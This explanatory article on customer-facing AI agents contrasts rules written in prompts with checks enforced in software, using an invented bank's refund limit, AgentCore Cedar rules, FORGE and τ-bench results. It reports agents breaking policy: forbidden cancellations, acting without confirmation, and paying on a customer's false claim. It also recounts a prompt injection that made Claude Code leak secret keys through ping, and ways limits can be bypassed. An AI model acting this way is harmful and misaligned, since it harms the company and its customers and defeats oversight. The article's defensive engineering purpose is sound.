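# Enforced constraints and prompted instructions in customer-facing AI agents

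## What a customer-facing agent is and where its rules can sit

A customer-facing agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and can use the company's systems on their behalf. In a bank's written chat, it might look up a balance, refund a fee or pass the conversation to a member of staff. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists account lookups and refunds for lost orders among the functions a developer could give a model.

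A company can give a customer-facing agent rules in two ways. It can write a rule into the text given to the model at the start of each conversation, or it can build the rule into the software around the model, so that the rule applies whatever the model produces. Customers will notice no difference between the two unless the model makes a mistake or a customer persuades it to break the rule.

Take an invented bank whose support agent has four rules:

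- It gives no investment advice.
- It refunds at most $100 in fees per customer per month.
- It reads only the accounts of the customer who has logged in.
- It hands every report of fraud to a person. (The usual word for such a handover is escalation.)

### The agent loop

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to building with the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments, and the bank's software runs the function. Some tool calls only read data, while those that change a record or move money are called write calls.

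When a customer asks for a $35 overdraft fee back, the exchange between software and model goes roughly like this:

1. The bank's software sends the model three things: the system prompt (the bank's standing text of instructions), a list of the available tools, and the customer's message.
2. The model outputs a tool call, here a request to list the customer's recent fees.
3. The software runs that function on the bank's records and gets a result: one overdraft fee, $35.
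4. The software sends the model a new request with the conversation so far and the tool result.
5. The model outputs another tool call, this time to refund the fee, and the software repeats steps 3 and 4. Once the model outputs only text, the loop ends and the customer reads that text as the reply.

Between a tool call and its execution there is a gap in which nothing has happened yet. The model has requested a refund in a form that a program can read field by field, and the bank's own code holds the request. Whether any money moves is up to that code. (There are exceptions. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and those have usually finished by the time the company's code receives anything.)

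### Five places for a rule

The customer in this example has already had $80 in fees refunded this month, so another $35 would bring her total to $115, which is $15 over the limit. The bank can state or test its limit at five points between her message and the reply.

The first place for a rule is the system prompt. The bank writes a sentence forbidding more than $100 in refunds per customer per month, and the model should then look up the customer's earlier refunds, add them up and decline any request that would exceed the limit. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude*, a guide to customer support agents, gives an example of such text for a fictional car insurer called Acme. Its five "guardrails" include instructions not to mention competitors' products or make promises the agent has no authority to make. The guide puts most of this text in the opening message of the conversation and very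 little in the field that developers call the system prompt, but models do not always obey instructions in either place.

A filter on incoming messages checks what the customer wrote. One example in OpenAI's developer documentation blocks requests for help with maths homework. The developer can make the agent wait for the filter's result or run both at once to save time, though the agent may then start work on a message that the filter rejects. This filter is not much use for the refund, because the customer's request is legitimate and doesn't reveal the earlier $80. It could help more with the fraud rule, by sending a message about a stolen card straight to a person.

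Next comes the gap between the model and the tool, where the bank can put an action check: software that examines a proposed tool call and allows or rejects it before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a check as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, with "allow" or "reject" as its output. For the bank, let *R* be the amount already refunded to this customer this month and *a* the amount in the new request. The check rejects the call when

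*R* + *a* > 100.

Here 80 + 35 = 115, so the refund does not run. The $35 would have passed on its own, so the check has to read the ledger as well as the request. The model receives the reason for the rejection instead of a tool result and can then try something else, such as refunding the remaining $20. Companies can buy this layer ready-made. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that intercepts every request passing through a gateway between the agent and its tools and evaluates it outside the agent's code. A company can also have the software pause a sensitive call until a person approves it.

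If the call gets through, it reaches the tool. The refund function might check the refund against the monthly limit before issuing it, or it might issue it without checking.

Last, a filter on replies examines the model's text before the customer reads it. By then the $35 has either been paid out or not, and the filter cannot reverse a payment. It might catch a reply that promises a refund the action check has just rejected. It is better suited to enforcing this bank's rule on investment advice, because the model can give advice in text alone, without a tool call.

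### Prompted instructions and enforced constraints

The sentence in the system prompt is a prompted instruction, a rule that the company gives the model as text and that works only if the model follows it. An enforced constraint is a rule that software outside the model applies to every interaction it covers, whatever the model outputs. The difference shows when the model breaks the rule. If the model outputs the forbidden refund call and the money can still go out, the bank has only a prompted instruction.

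A rule's location in the company's files is a poor guide to whether it is enforced or prompted. Developers write a description of each tool in their code, but OpenAI notes that the software inserts those definitions into the system message, so a refund limit written there is still an instruction for the model to read. The Acme example has an enforced constraint alongside its five written guardrails. Its sample code runs the insurance-quote function and raises an error if the model requests any other tool, regardless of what a customer types.

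OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. If the order number is known, the code should supply it to the refund function, and the model should have no field for it. Our bank can treat account numbers the same way, taking the number from the login session so that the model can't enter somebody else's.

Prompts are still useful, because much of what a company wants from its agent, such as patience, tact and a sense of when a customer is confused, is hard to write as a condition on a database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff in which the formal rules it uses carry a formal guarantee of enforcement but are less expressive than natural language, which has no such guarantee.

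An enforced constraint applies only to the interactions it covers, though. If the bank checks calls to the refund tool but not to a second tool for goodwill credits, the model can bypass the refund limit by paying the customer her $35 as a credit.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had this problem long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers shared by people with different security clearances, many of whom could write and run their own programs. The panel assumed that one of these users might be hostile, so it proposed controlling what each program could reach. It would do this with a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user is allowed to do. The list can be pictured as a table with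 users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The study's second volume credits the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, among others.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that the first two hold. A Honeywell computer of the day fell short. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the third requirement, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too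 many to test completely.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, treats the language model as Anderson treated the untrusted program. It assumes nothing about how well the model behaves or resists manipulation, and it calls for the same protection whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model error or the model's own goals.

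To invoke the check on every relevant request, the bank must route every tool that can pay a customer through it, including any that issues goodwill credits. The facts the check relies on must be as tamper-proof as the rule. If the agent keeps the month's refund total in a notes field that it can edit, it can make room for more refunds by changing that total, however well the bank has protected the $100 limit. The check is easily small enough to test, since it is a one-line sum that an engineer can try at $99, $100 and $101. A rule in a system prompt meets these requirements poorly, because nothing guarantees that the model will apply it to a given request, and nobody can completely test the model.

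Whoever designs a check must decide what happens when it crashes. Reddy and colleagues built theirs to let the call through, because they did not want faults in the check to cause false blocks, meaning rejections of things the policy allows. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a bank it would remove the limit whenever the check crashed, which goes against Anderson's second requirement.

The reference monitor also relies on the system having identified each user correctly, a limit Anderson stated. If someone logs in with a stolen password, the monitor will grant them the account holder's access.

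### Whether a check runs and whether it is right

Even if the bank has done all of this and the check runs on every payment, its verdicts can still be wrong. People often confuse whether a check always runs with whether its verdicts are correct, perhaps because the word "enforced" seems to imply both.

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a reference monitor for agents. It guarantees only that the system follows the policy as written, and only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts. If the policy omits a condition that somebody meant to include, the monitor cannot supply it.

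Both kinds of error could happen at the bank. A programmer might code the limit per account when the policy is per customer, so a customer with three accounts could collect $300. Or the ledger might post refunds overnight, so the check would count this morning's $80 as zero and let the $35 go out. In both cases the check runs as built. *Agenra* (2026) describes a similar case with another monitor for agents, which correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses but gets the wrong address from a compromised directory.

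*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its designers had mistakenly left out the network command "ping". Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through ping.

All of these are deterministic checks. They use no language model and always return the same result for the same inputs, so their errors are repeatable. An engineer who finds the per-account mistake can fix it once. A model-judged check relies on a language model or a trained classifier, which can be wrong about a particular case even when the rule and the facts are correct.

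To enforce its rule on investment advice, the bank more or less has to use a model-judged check, because no field in a reply marks it as advice. The bank can run a classifier on every reply, with no way to bypass it, which meets the requirement that the check always runs. But the classifier can still misjudge replies. If a customer asks whether to put her bonus in a savings account or a fund, and the agent replies that most people her age would pick the fund, the classifier may well let that pass. It may also block a reply that only explains what a fund is.

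Products can mix the two kinds. AWS lets a policy use a score from a separate safety filter, such as one for how much a message resembles an attack, and FORGE allows classifiers inside its rules. A rule such as "reject above 0.8" is fixed and exact, but the score is a classifier's estimate, so a check built on it is still model-judged.

### Permissive tools and silent violations

When a forbidden call reaches a tool, the result depends on how the company wrote the tool. A permissive tool carries out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues give the example of an airline's cancellation function that checks whether the reservation exists and then marks it as cancelled. The function does not check the fare class or whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, though the airline's policy may forbid the cancellation for either reason.

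A self-enforcing tool tests the policy's conditions itself and returns an error when they are not met, so it is an enforced constraint in its own right. In the same paper, a retailer's function cancels an order only if the order is still pending and the reason is valid. Otherwise it changes nothing and returns an error that the model can respond to. An action check in front of such a tool would mostly repeat the tool's own test, but in front of a permissive tool it may be the only test.

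Without that test, the bank can end up with a silent violation, which is a forbidden write call that succeeds without any error and leaves a normal-looking transcript. The model requests the $35 refund, the permissive tool reports success, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. To detect the violation, the bank has to add up the month's refunds from its own ledger and compare the total with the limit.

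## How reliably agents follow rules written in the prompt

The bank's sentence about $100 in refunds affects the agent only because the developer of its model trained the model to act on such sentences. A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it might respond to a list of rules by writing more rules. The developer then trains it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's ratings of its output, until it usually follows instructions. This training doesn't determine whose instruction the model will follow when the system prompt forbids a refund and the customer asks for one, since both reach the model as text in the same input.

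### Ranking the company above the customer

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing language models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, the privileged state normally reserved for the core of the operating system. An instruction from a stranger could carry as much weight as one from the company deploying the model. The paper proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), that first attempt trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts, using three levels of privilege. The 2026 paper extends the method to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

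The comparison with an operating system is imperfect because a processor blocks any program that lacks the right privilege, whatever the program contains, while a trained model only tends to favour the company's text. More training can strengthen that tendency without making it a guarantee.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, its 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes mistook a steering message for a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. It reports that Astra takes in new requirements without losing track of the overall task. However, measuring how often an agent follows a company's rule throughout a customer conversation requires running such conversations and counting the results.

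### Tests with simulated customers

Many measurements of how reliably agents follow prompted rules use τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a family of benchmarks from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up an imaginary retailer and airline, each with a database, tools and a written policy that goes into the agent's system prompt. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. In one script, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. The script also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

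The script and the policy together allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, the software compares the database with that outcome and checks that the agent's replies included any figures the customer needed. The agent can word its replies as it likes, and nobody has to judge the conversation.

However, this scoring detects a violation only if it leaves a trace in one of those two places. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the retailer's policy but can still pass. For our bank, the scoring would detect a refund over $100 but miss investment advice or a look into someone else's account, because neither changes a record.

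*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms company whose customers have to do some of the work themselves. The agent can enable roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on her phone, so the agent has to talk her through it. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecoms tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026), adds voice calls and banking tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking tasks, whose rules and product terms are spread over 698 documents. The agent must search these to learn the policy and even which tools it has. The best model at publication, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind.

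Some of the older scores are too low because the tests contain errors. Princeton's agent leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In some of them, Princeton notes, the answer key required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Princeton reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 without known faults. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that these mistakes made success impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecoms ones. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, partly on the basis of an audit by Amazon.

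### Counting repeated attempts

The same request can go well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, because the customer words it differently and the model's output varies. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all of *k* independent attempts. (Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. That suits code, where a developer can test several versions and keep the good one, but a bank's customer gets a single attempt.)

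To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. Then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure.

Suppose the bank runs its overdraft-fee conversation five times and the agent applies the refund limit correctly in four of them, so *n* = 5 and *c* = 4:

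- For *k* = 1, the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8.
- For *k* = 2, there are 10 possible pairs of attempts and 6 of them contain no failure, which gives 0.6.
- For *k* = 5, there is only one group, and it includes the failure, so the estimate is 0.

The formula counts groups instead of squaring 0.8 to get 0.64 for two attempts, because squaring gives a result that is slightly too high on average.

Scores can fall quickly as *k* grows. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed just over 60% of retail tasks at a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The small model that Reddy and colleagues tested on airline tasks fell from 29.6% at one attempt to 8.0% at five, or four tasks out of 50.

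Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, ran a newer model, GPT-5.4, four times on every task, with the rules in the prompt and no external checks. They reported separately on the tasks where the agent has to refuse something the policy forbids.

| Business | All tasks, pass^1 | All tasks, pass^4 | Refusal tasks, pass^1 | Refusal tasks, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% | 86.5% | 75.0% |
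| Retail | 80.0% | 59.6% | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Telecoms | 38.4% | 19.3% | 72.1% | 44.2% |

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by booking the wrong flight or leaving a permitted request half done. The refusal columns are a closer measure of how reliably agents obey prohibitions in the prompt, although the retail figures are based on only seven tasks.

The airline's refusal tasks also show that failures can cluster on a few tasks. The agent attempted each of the 24 tasks four times and failed 13 of the 96 attempts. If every task had carried the same risk, the agent would have succeeded on all four attempts for about 56% of the tasks. It did so for 75%, because all 13 failures fell on six tasks, where it failed more than half the time. A bank that tests its agent on a handful of ordinary requests could easily miss the ones that go wrong.

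GPT-5.4 scores 98.9% on the telecoms tasks in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, but Kang and colleagues measured 38.4%. Part of the difference may come from how much the model reasons before it acts. In Shi and colleagues' banking tests, GPT-5.2 completed 32.7% of tasks with reasoning set to high and 15.7% with it off, even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed. Results also vary by channel. Sierra reports about 85% for text agents that reason and 26–38% for voice agents on realistic phone lines. A company that turns reasoning down to get faster replies can't assume that the leaderboard score still applies.

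### Causes of failure

Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail conversations that GPT-4o failed. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it made a wrong decision by misunderstanding or ignoring a rule. For instance, the retailer's exchange tool works only once per order, so the policy requires the agent to collect every item before using it. The agent exchanged one item immediately, and the customer could not exchange the other.

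Rules get harder to follow as their number grows. Shi and colleagues put a bank's entire set of documents, around 195,000 tokens (word fragments), into the system prompt, and the best models completed about 12% of the tasks. The same models completed about 33% when they received only the documents each task required. Much of the extra text was product information, so this comparison measures the effect of extra text in general more than the effect of the number of rules.

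Rules can also affect one another. The bank in these tests automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute pending. When a customer asked for both a dispute and a higher limit, many agents handled the requests in the order she mentioned them. Ordering errors like this made up about 5% of all failures.

An agent may complete a task successfully without using the policy in its prompt. Yao and colleagues deleted the policy and ran the tests again. GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, apparently because common sense was enough for most of the tasks it completed. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, such as baggage allowances that vary with membership tier and cabin, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The policy made little difference to GPT-3.5 on the airline tasks, where it scored 10.8% with the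 policy and 9.6% without it. A $100 monthly limit is also an arbitrary rule, because a model couldn't infer that figure from common sense.

Long conversations are a separate problem. In the telecoms tests, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Some of that is because errors compound. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time will get seven in a row right only 48% of the time. Having to talk to the customer also lowers success. When Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent control of the phone, success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Scores still fell as tasks grew longer, so conversation cannot be the whole explanation. In the retail tests, 19% of GPT-4o's failures were requests that it only partly completed. For example, one customer wanted a wrong address fixed in all her orders,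 and the agent stopped after checking one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better at keeping track of earlier constraints.

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, compared three models on the airline's 24 refusal tasks, in which a customer wants something the rules forbid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on 96% of these tasks, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so on 75%. On the other 26 tasks, in which the agent had to carry out a permitted change by the proper procedure, the rates fell to 50% for Sonnet, 19% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Gemini. Giving in to customers is therefore a real weakness in two of the three models, but a smaller one than mishandling requests that the policy allows.

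Customers may also make false claims. In one of the banking tasks, the agent opens a dispute over a transaction and the system replies that the dispute is under review. The customer then says that all her disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to trusting the customer like this. The figure is rough because the researchers sorted explanations written by a language model. It is also a share of failures on all tasks, few of which include a false claim, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to believe one. At our bank, the equivalent would be a customer who says that the $80 refunded earlier this month was a mistake and has already been taken back.

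Finally, some people write text intended to override the company's instructions, either in their own messages or in a document the agent will read. Instruction-hierarchy training is largely a response to this. The failure rates above come from simulated customers who mostly want ordinary things. They are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works and then reuse it.

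### A million conversations

Suppose the bank has a million conversations a year in which the refund limit matters, and its agent follows the rule in 99% of them. That rate would be excellent compared with those in the table above, but the agent would still break the rule 10,000 times. If each breach overpays a customer by $15, the bank loses $150,000. It may accept that loss, but it would probably not accept 10,000 fraud reports never reaching a person.

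With more rules, the chance of a clean conversation shrinks. If ten rules all apply to a conversation, and the agent follows each 99% of the time independently of the others, it follows all ten with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

About 96,000 of the million conversations would then include at least one violation. The rules are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has lost track of the conversation may break several at once. However much the failures overlap, the share of conversations with no violations would be between 90%, if failures never coincided, and 99%, if they always did.

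### Whether better models make enforcement unnecessary

Many of the figures above come from models that are already out of date, and there is good evidence that the problem will go away as models improve. The leading score on the banking tasks doubled between March and December 2026. The best published score on telecoms rose from around 50% in 2025 to 99.3%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet's near-perfect record on the airline's refusals is further evidence of this.

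Progress is uneven, though. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists the German developer Aleph Alpha's own results for its model Kolibri-1, as recorded in October 2026, of 94.7% on telecoms, 76.7% on the airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking. A model that follows one company's policy well evidently may not follow another's as well. Reddy and colleagues' checks rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 airline conversations with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than their small one, though some of those rejections may have been false blocks. Even a 99.3% success rate, if it held for real customers, would mean 7,000 failed conversations in a million.

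Even with a better model, the bank still has to verify that the failure rate is low. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 test conversations without a mistake. The bank therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. Those tests would have to resemble what real customers do, and the bank would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model or rewrote the prompt. The one-line refund check, by contrast, needs only a handful of tests.

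Better models are a weak reason to drop the check on a rule like the refund limit, because the check takes little compute and a good model will rarely trigger it. They are a stronger reason when software cannot test the rule exactly. The bank's ban on investment advice, for example, needs a check by a model, which also makes mistakes, and a sufficiently good agent might break the rule less often than the check misjudges a reply. Where the harm is small and easy to reverse, the bank could reasonably decide to rely on the agent alone.

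### What prompts do better than code

A large part of any service policy concerns the conversation. Kang and colleagues estimate in *POLICYGUARD* that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements are procedural, such as offering insurance and noting the answer, or getting a clear yes before booking. A model that reads the conversation can usually detect that a customer agreed, whether she wrote "go ahead" or "fine, do it", but a check that reads only the fields of a tool call cannot.

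Tone is even harder to put into code. If a customer asking about a fee mentions that her husband has just died, a prompt instruction to treat bereaved customers gently will do more to help the agent respond appropriately than any coded check on the fee ledger.

Prompted agents also handle unplanned events better. In one of Shi and colleagues' scripts, a customer has the agent freeze all three of her debit cards, then says she has found one in a jacket pocket. A programmer could write a branch for that, but would have to anticipate it. The retail test without a policy suggests how much a model can do with common sense alone, at least in a business whose rules are close to what people would expect.

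Even when software enforces a rule, the bank has reason to keep it in the prompt. An agent that doesn't know about the $100 limit may promise the customer her $35, then have to take the promise back when the software rejects the call. If the agent has read the rule, it can look up the earlier $80 first and offer her the $20 she is still entitled to.

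## Permitted actions: checking each tool call before it runs

If the prompt includes the $100 limit, the model will request fewer forbidden refunds, and an action check can stop the ones it still requests. The check works the same way whether the model misread the rule, lost track of it or a customer persuaded it to break the rule.

### The check as a function

In symbols, the action check that Reddy and colleagues define is a function

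*c*(*t*, *x*, *s*) ∈ {allow, reject},

where *t* is the name of the tool, *x* is the arguments of the call and *s* is the current state of the company's records. For the refund limit, *x* contains the requested amount and *s* contains the customer's earlier refunds this month.

The model writes *t* and *x*, so a model error or a manipulative customer can affect both. The bank's own systems supply *s*, including the identity of the customer who logged in. A check is therefore safer the more it relies on *s*.

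The verdict can depend only on these three inputs. If the bank wanted a customer's explicit yes before each refund, *s* would have to include the conversation as well as the ledger.

### What the model receives after a rejection

Suppose a customer asks for $140 in fees back and the model goes along with it. If the bank uses Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the ready-made service from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), the request goes through these steps:

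1. The model outputs a call to the refund tool with the amount 140.
2. The agent's software sends the call to a gateway, along with a token from the customer's login.
3. The gateway passes the request to a policy engine, which evaluates the bank's rules and finds none that permits it.
4. The gateway returns an error in place of a result. The refund function never runs.
5. The agent's software adds the error to the conversation and sends it to the model, which outputs either a reply to the customer or another tool call.

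The sample error returned to the model in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* reports that the call was "not allowed due to policy enforcement" and that no policy applied to it. The error doesn't include a limit, so a model whose prompt doesn't include the limit either has no basis for choosing an amount that would pass.

When FORGE, the reference monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, blocks a tool call, it returns a reason and can add a suggestion. In one test, the reason for blocking an email was that it would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and the suggestion was not to write to outside addresses. For the refund, the most useful message would give the monthly limit and the amount the customer has left. The bank should leave out anything the customer shouldn't see, such as a fraud score, because the model may repeat it to her.

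### A gateway between the agent and its tools

AWS released the service for general use in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Checks written into each tool are more robust than prompts, but AWS argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that they become hard to audit once they are scattered over many tools and services. The service therefore puts the checks in one place, at a gateway, where a security team can read and change them without touching the agent's code.

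The company writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what. A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid". It then names a principal (whoever is making the request), an action (here, a tool) and a resource (here, the gateway), and it can add conditions. Cedar has no loops, so an evaluation always finishes, usually quickly.

The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Rule order makes no difference. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every gold refund, because the second rule overrides the first for refunds under $100 and no rule permits larger ones.

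The engine denies any call that no rule permits, so an engine with no rules denies everything. This default is useful when a company adds tools. If a developer at the bank puts a new goodwill-credit tool behind the gateway, the agent can't use it until somebody writes a rule for it. If the engine allowed calls by default, the agent could use the tool without any limit until somebody noticed the missing rule.

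When the agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the rules would always deny. The model is then unlikely to call them, and the gateway would deny the call if it did. A tool stays on the list if the rules could allow some calls to it, so the refund tool would appear even though the gateway will reject a $140 refund.

### The refund limit as a Cedar rule

A first attempt at the bank's limit might look like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

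```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___refund_fee",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

The last line refers to the amount in the model's tool call. For a $60 refund, the condition is true, so the rule permits the call, and it goes through because no rule forbids it. For a $140 refund, the condition is false and no other rule permits the call, so the engine denies it by default.

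Even a short rule is easy to get slightly wrong. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its code tests whether the amount is below 500, so it would wrongly block a refund of exactly $500.

A bigger problem with the bank's rule is that refunds can pass individually but exceed the limit together. A customer with no earlier refunds this month could ask for $60 on the 3rd and another $60 on the 20th, and she would receive $120. The agent could also get past the limit within a single conversation, without any bad intent on the customer's part. After the engine rejects $140, the agent might request $100 and then $40 to complete the refund, and both would pass.

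The rule leaves out *R*, the amount already refunded. Standard Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so *R* has to come from outside Cedar.

### Supplying the total from the ledger

AgentCore lets a company run its own code, called an interceptor, on each request before Cedar evaluates it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, explains that an interceptor can add information for the rules to use. The bank's interceptor could look up the month's refunds in the ledger and add the total to the request. The rule would then test the sum of that total and the new amount. On the second request, the sum would be 60 + 60 = 120, and the engine would deny the refund.

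The interceptor has to overwrite any total already in the request. Otherwise, a customer could bypass the limit by persuading the model to enter zero.

### Rules with a memory of the session

AWS also offers rules, described in its *Temporal policies*, that keep their own history. Their verdicts depend on what the agent did earlier in the same session. Companies write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. Such a rule can require that an event happened within a given time, or that nothing has cancelled it since. It can also count events or add up amounts.

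AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a spending cap that forbids a transfer if the session's transfers over the last five minutes, including the new one, total 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000 each, the first two go through and the engine denies the third. A similar rule for the bank would forbid any refund that took the session's refunds above $100, so it would stop the second $60 refund if the customer asked for both in one chat.

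It wouldn't work as a monthly limit, though. A temporal rule can cover at most 24 hours, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS recommends one session per conversation, so a customer could collect $60, open a new chat and collect another $60. AWS warns that a per-session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller", because the caller supplies the session's ID. The bank could instead use one permanent ID per customer, which AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests for daily budgets, but the 24-hour maximum would still apply. Adding or updating a temporal rule also ends every open session, so each time the bank did this, every customer's count would restart from zero.

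Temporal rules work better for keeping one conversation consistent. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session, so the engine denies a transfer to an account number the model made up. Another makes each approval valid for a single transfer.

How a company combines its rules matters as much as how it writes each one. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another reposted AWS article, describes an imaginary private bank whose agent may trade at most $60,000 per session and must have fetched a recent market price before each trade. Each requirement is a separate permit rule, but one matching permit is enough to allow a trade. If the bank used these rules together, a trade with a recent price would go through even after the session had passed $60,000. The budget rule as printed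 also adds up a field from requests for market prices instead of from the trades. The cap in AWS's own documentation avoids the first problem because it is a forbid rule, which no permit can override.

### FORGE and rules about influence

FORGE uses a more detailed history than a list of the session's tool calls. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases, in which each rule derives a new fact from known ones. The refund limit could look like this:

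```
Deny(a) :- RefundFee(a), Amount(a, x), RefundedThisMonth(r), r + x > 100.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The rule denies action *a* if it is a fee refund of *x* dollars, the customer has already received *r* dollars in refunds this month, and *x* and *r* add up to more than 100.

Datalog rules can also refer to themselves. One of FORGE's rules marks an event as tainted if it depends on another tainted event, so the mark passes along a chain of any length. If the agent reads a stranger's document, summarises it and then writes an email based on the summary, the email is tainted too.

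To follow such chains, FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When the agent requests an action, FORGE holds the call until its record of those events is complete. It then applies the rules to those events, the details of the call and the user's verified identity. If the rules produce "deny", FORGE blocks the call, even if they also produce "allow". If they produce neither, it applies the company's chosen default.

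Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each task four times with FORGE and four times without. The agents had the company's policy in their prompts in every run. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline conversations and 153 calls in 131 of the 1,368 retail conversations. Of the blocked airline calls, 42 were cancellations that failed the eligibility rules and 22 would have added bags the customer hadn't asked for. Retail agents tried to act without the customer's confirmation 27 times and got the destination of a refund wrong 24 times.

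The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 improved the most on airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, probably by chance, since FORGE blocked it on only two of the 50 tasks.

The checks took almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, the median authorization took 0.19 milliseconds measured on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Averaged over the three models, mean runtime changed by under 7% and the cost of model calls by under 4%. The largest slowdown for any one model was about 8%, for Gemini on the airline tasks, where the average conversation went from 63 to 68 seconds.

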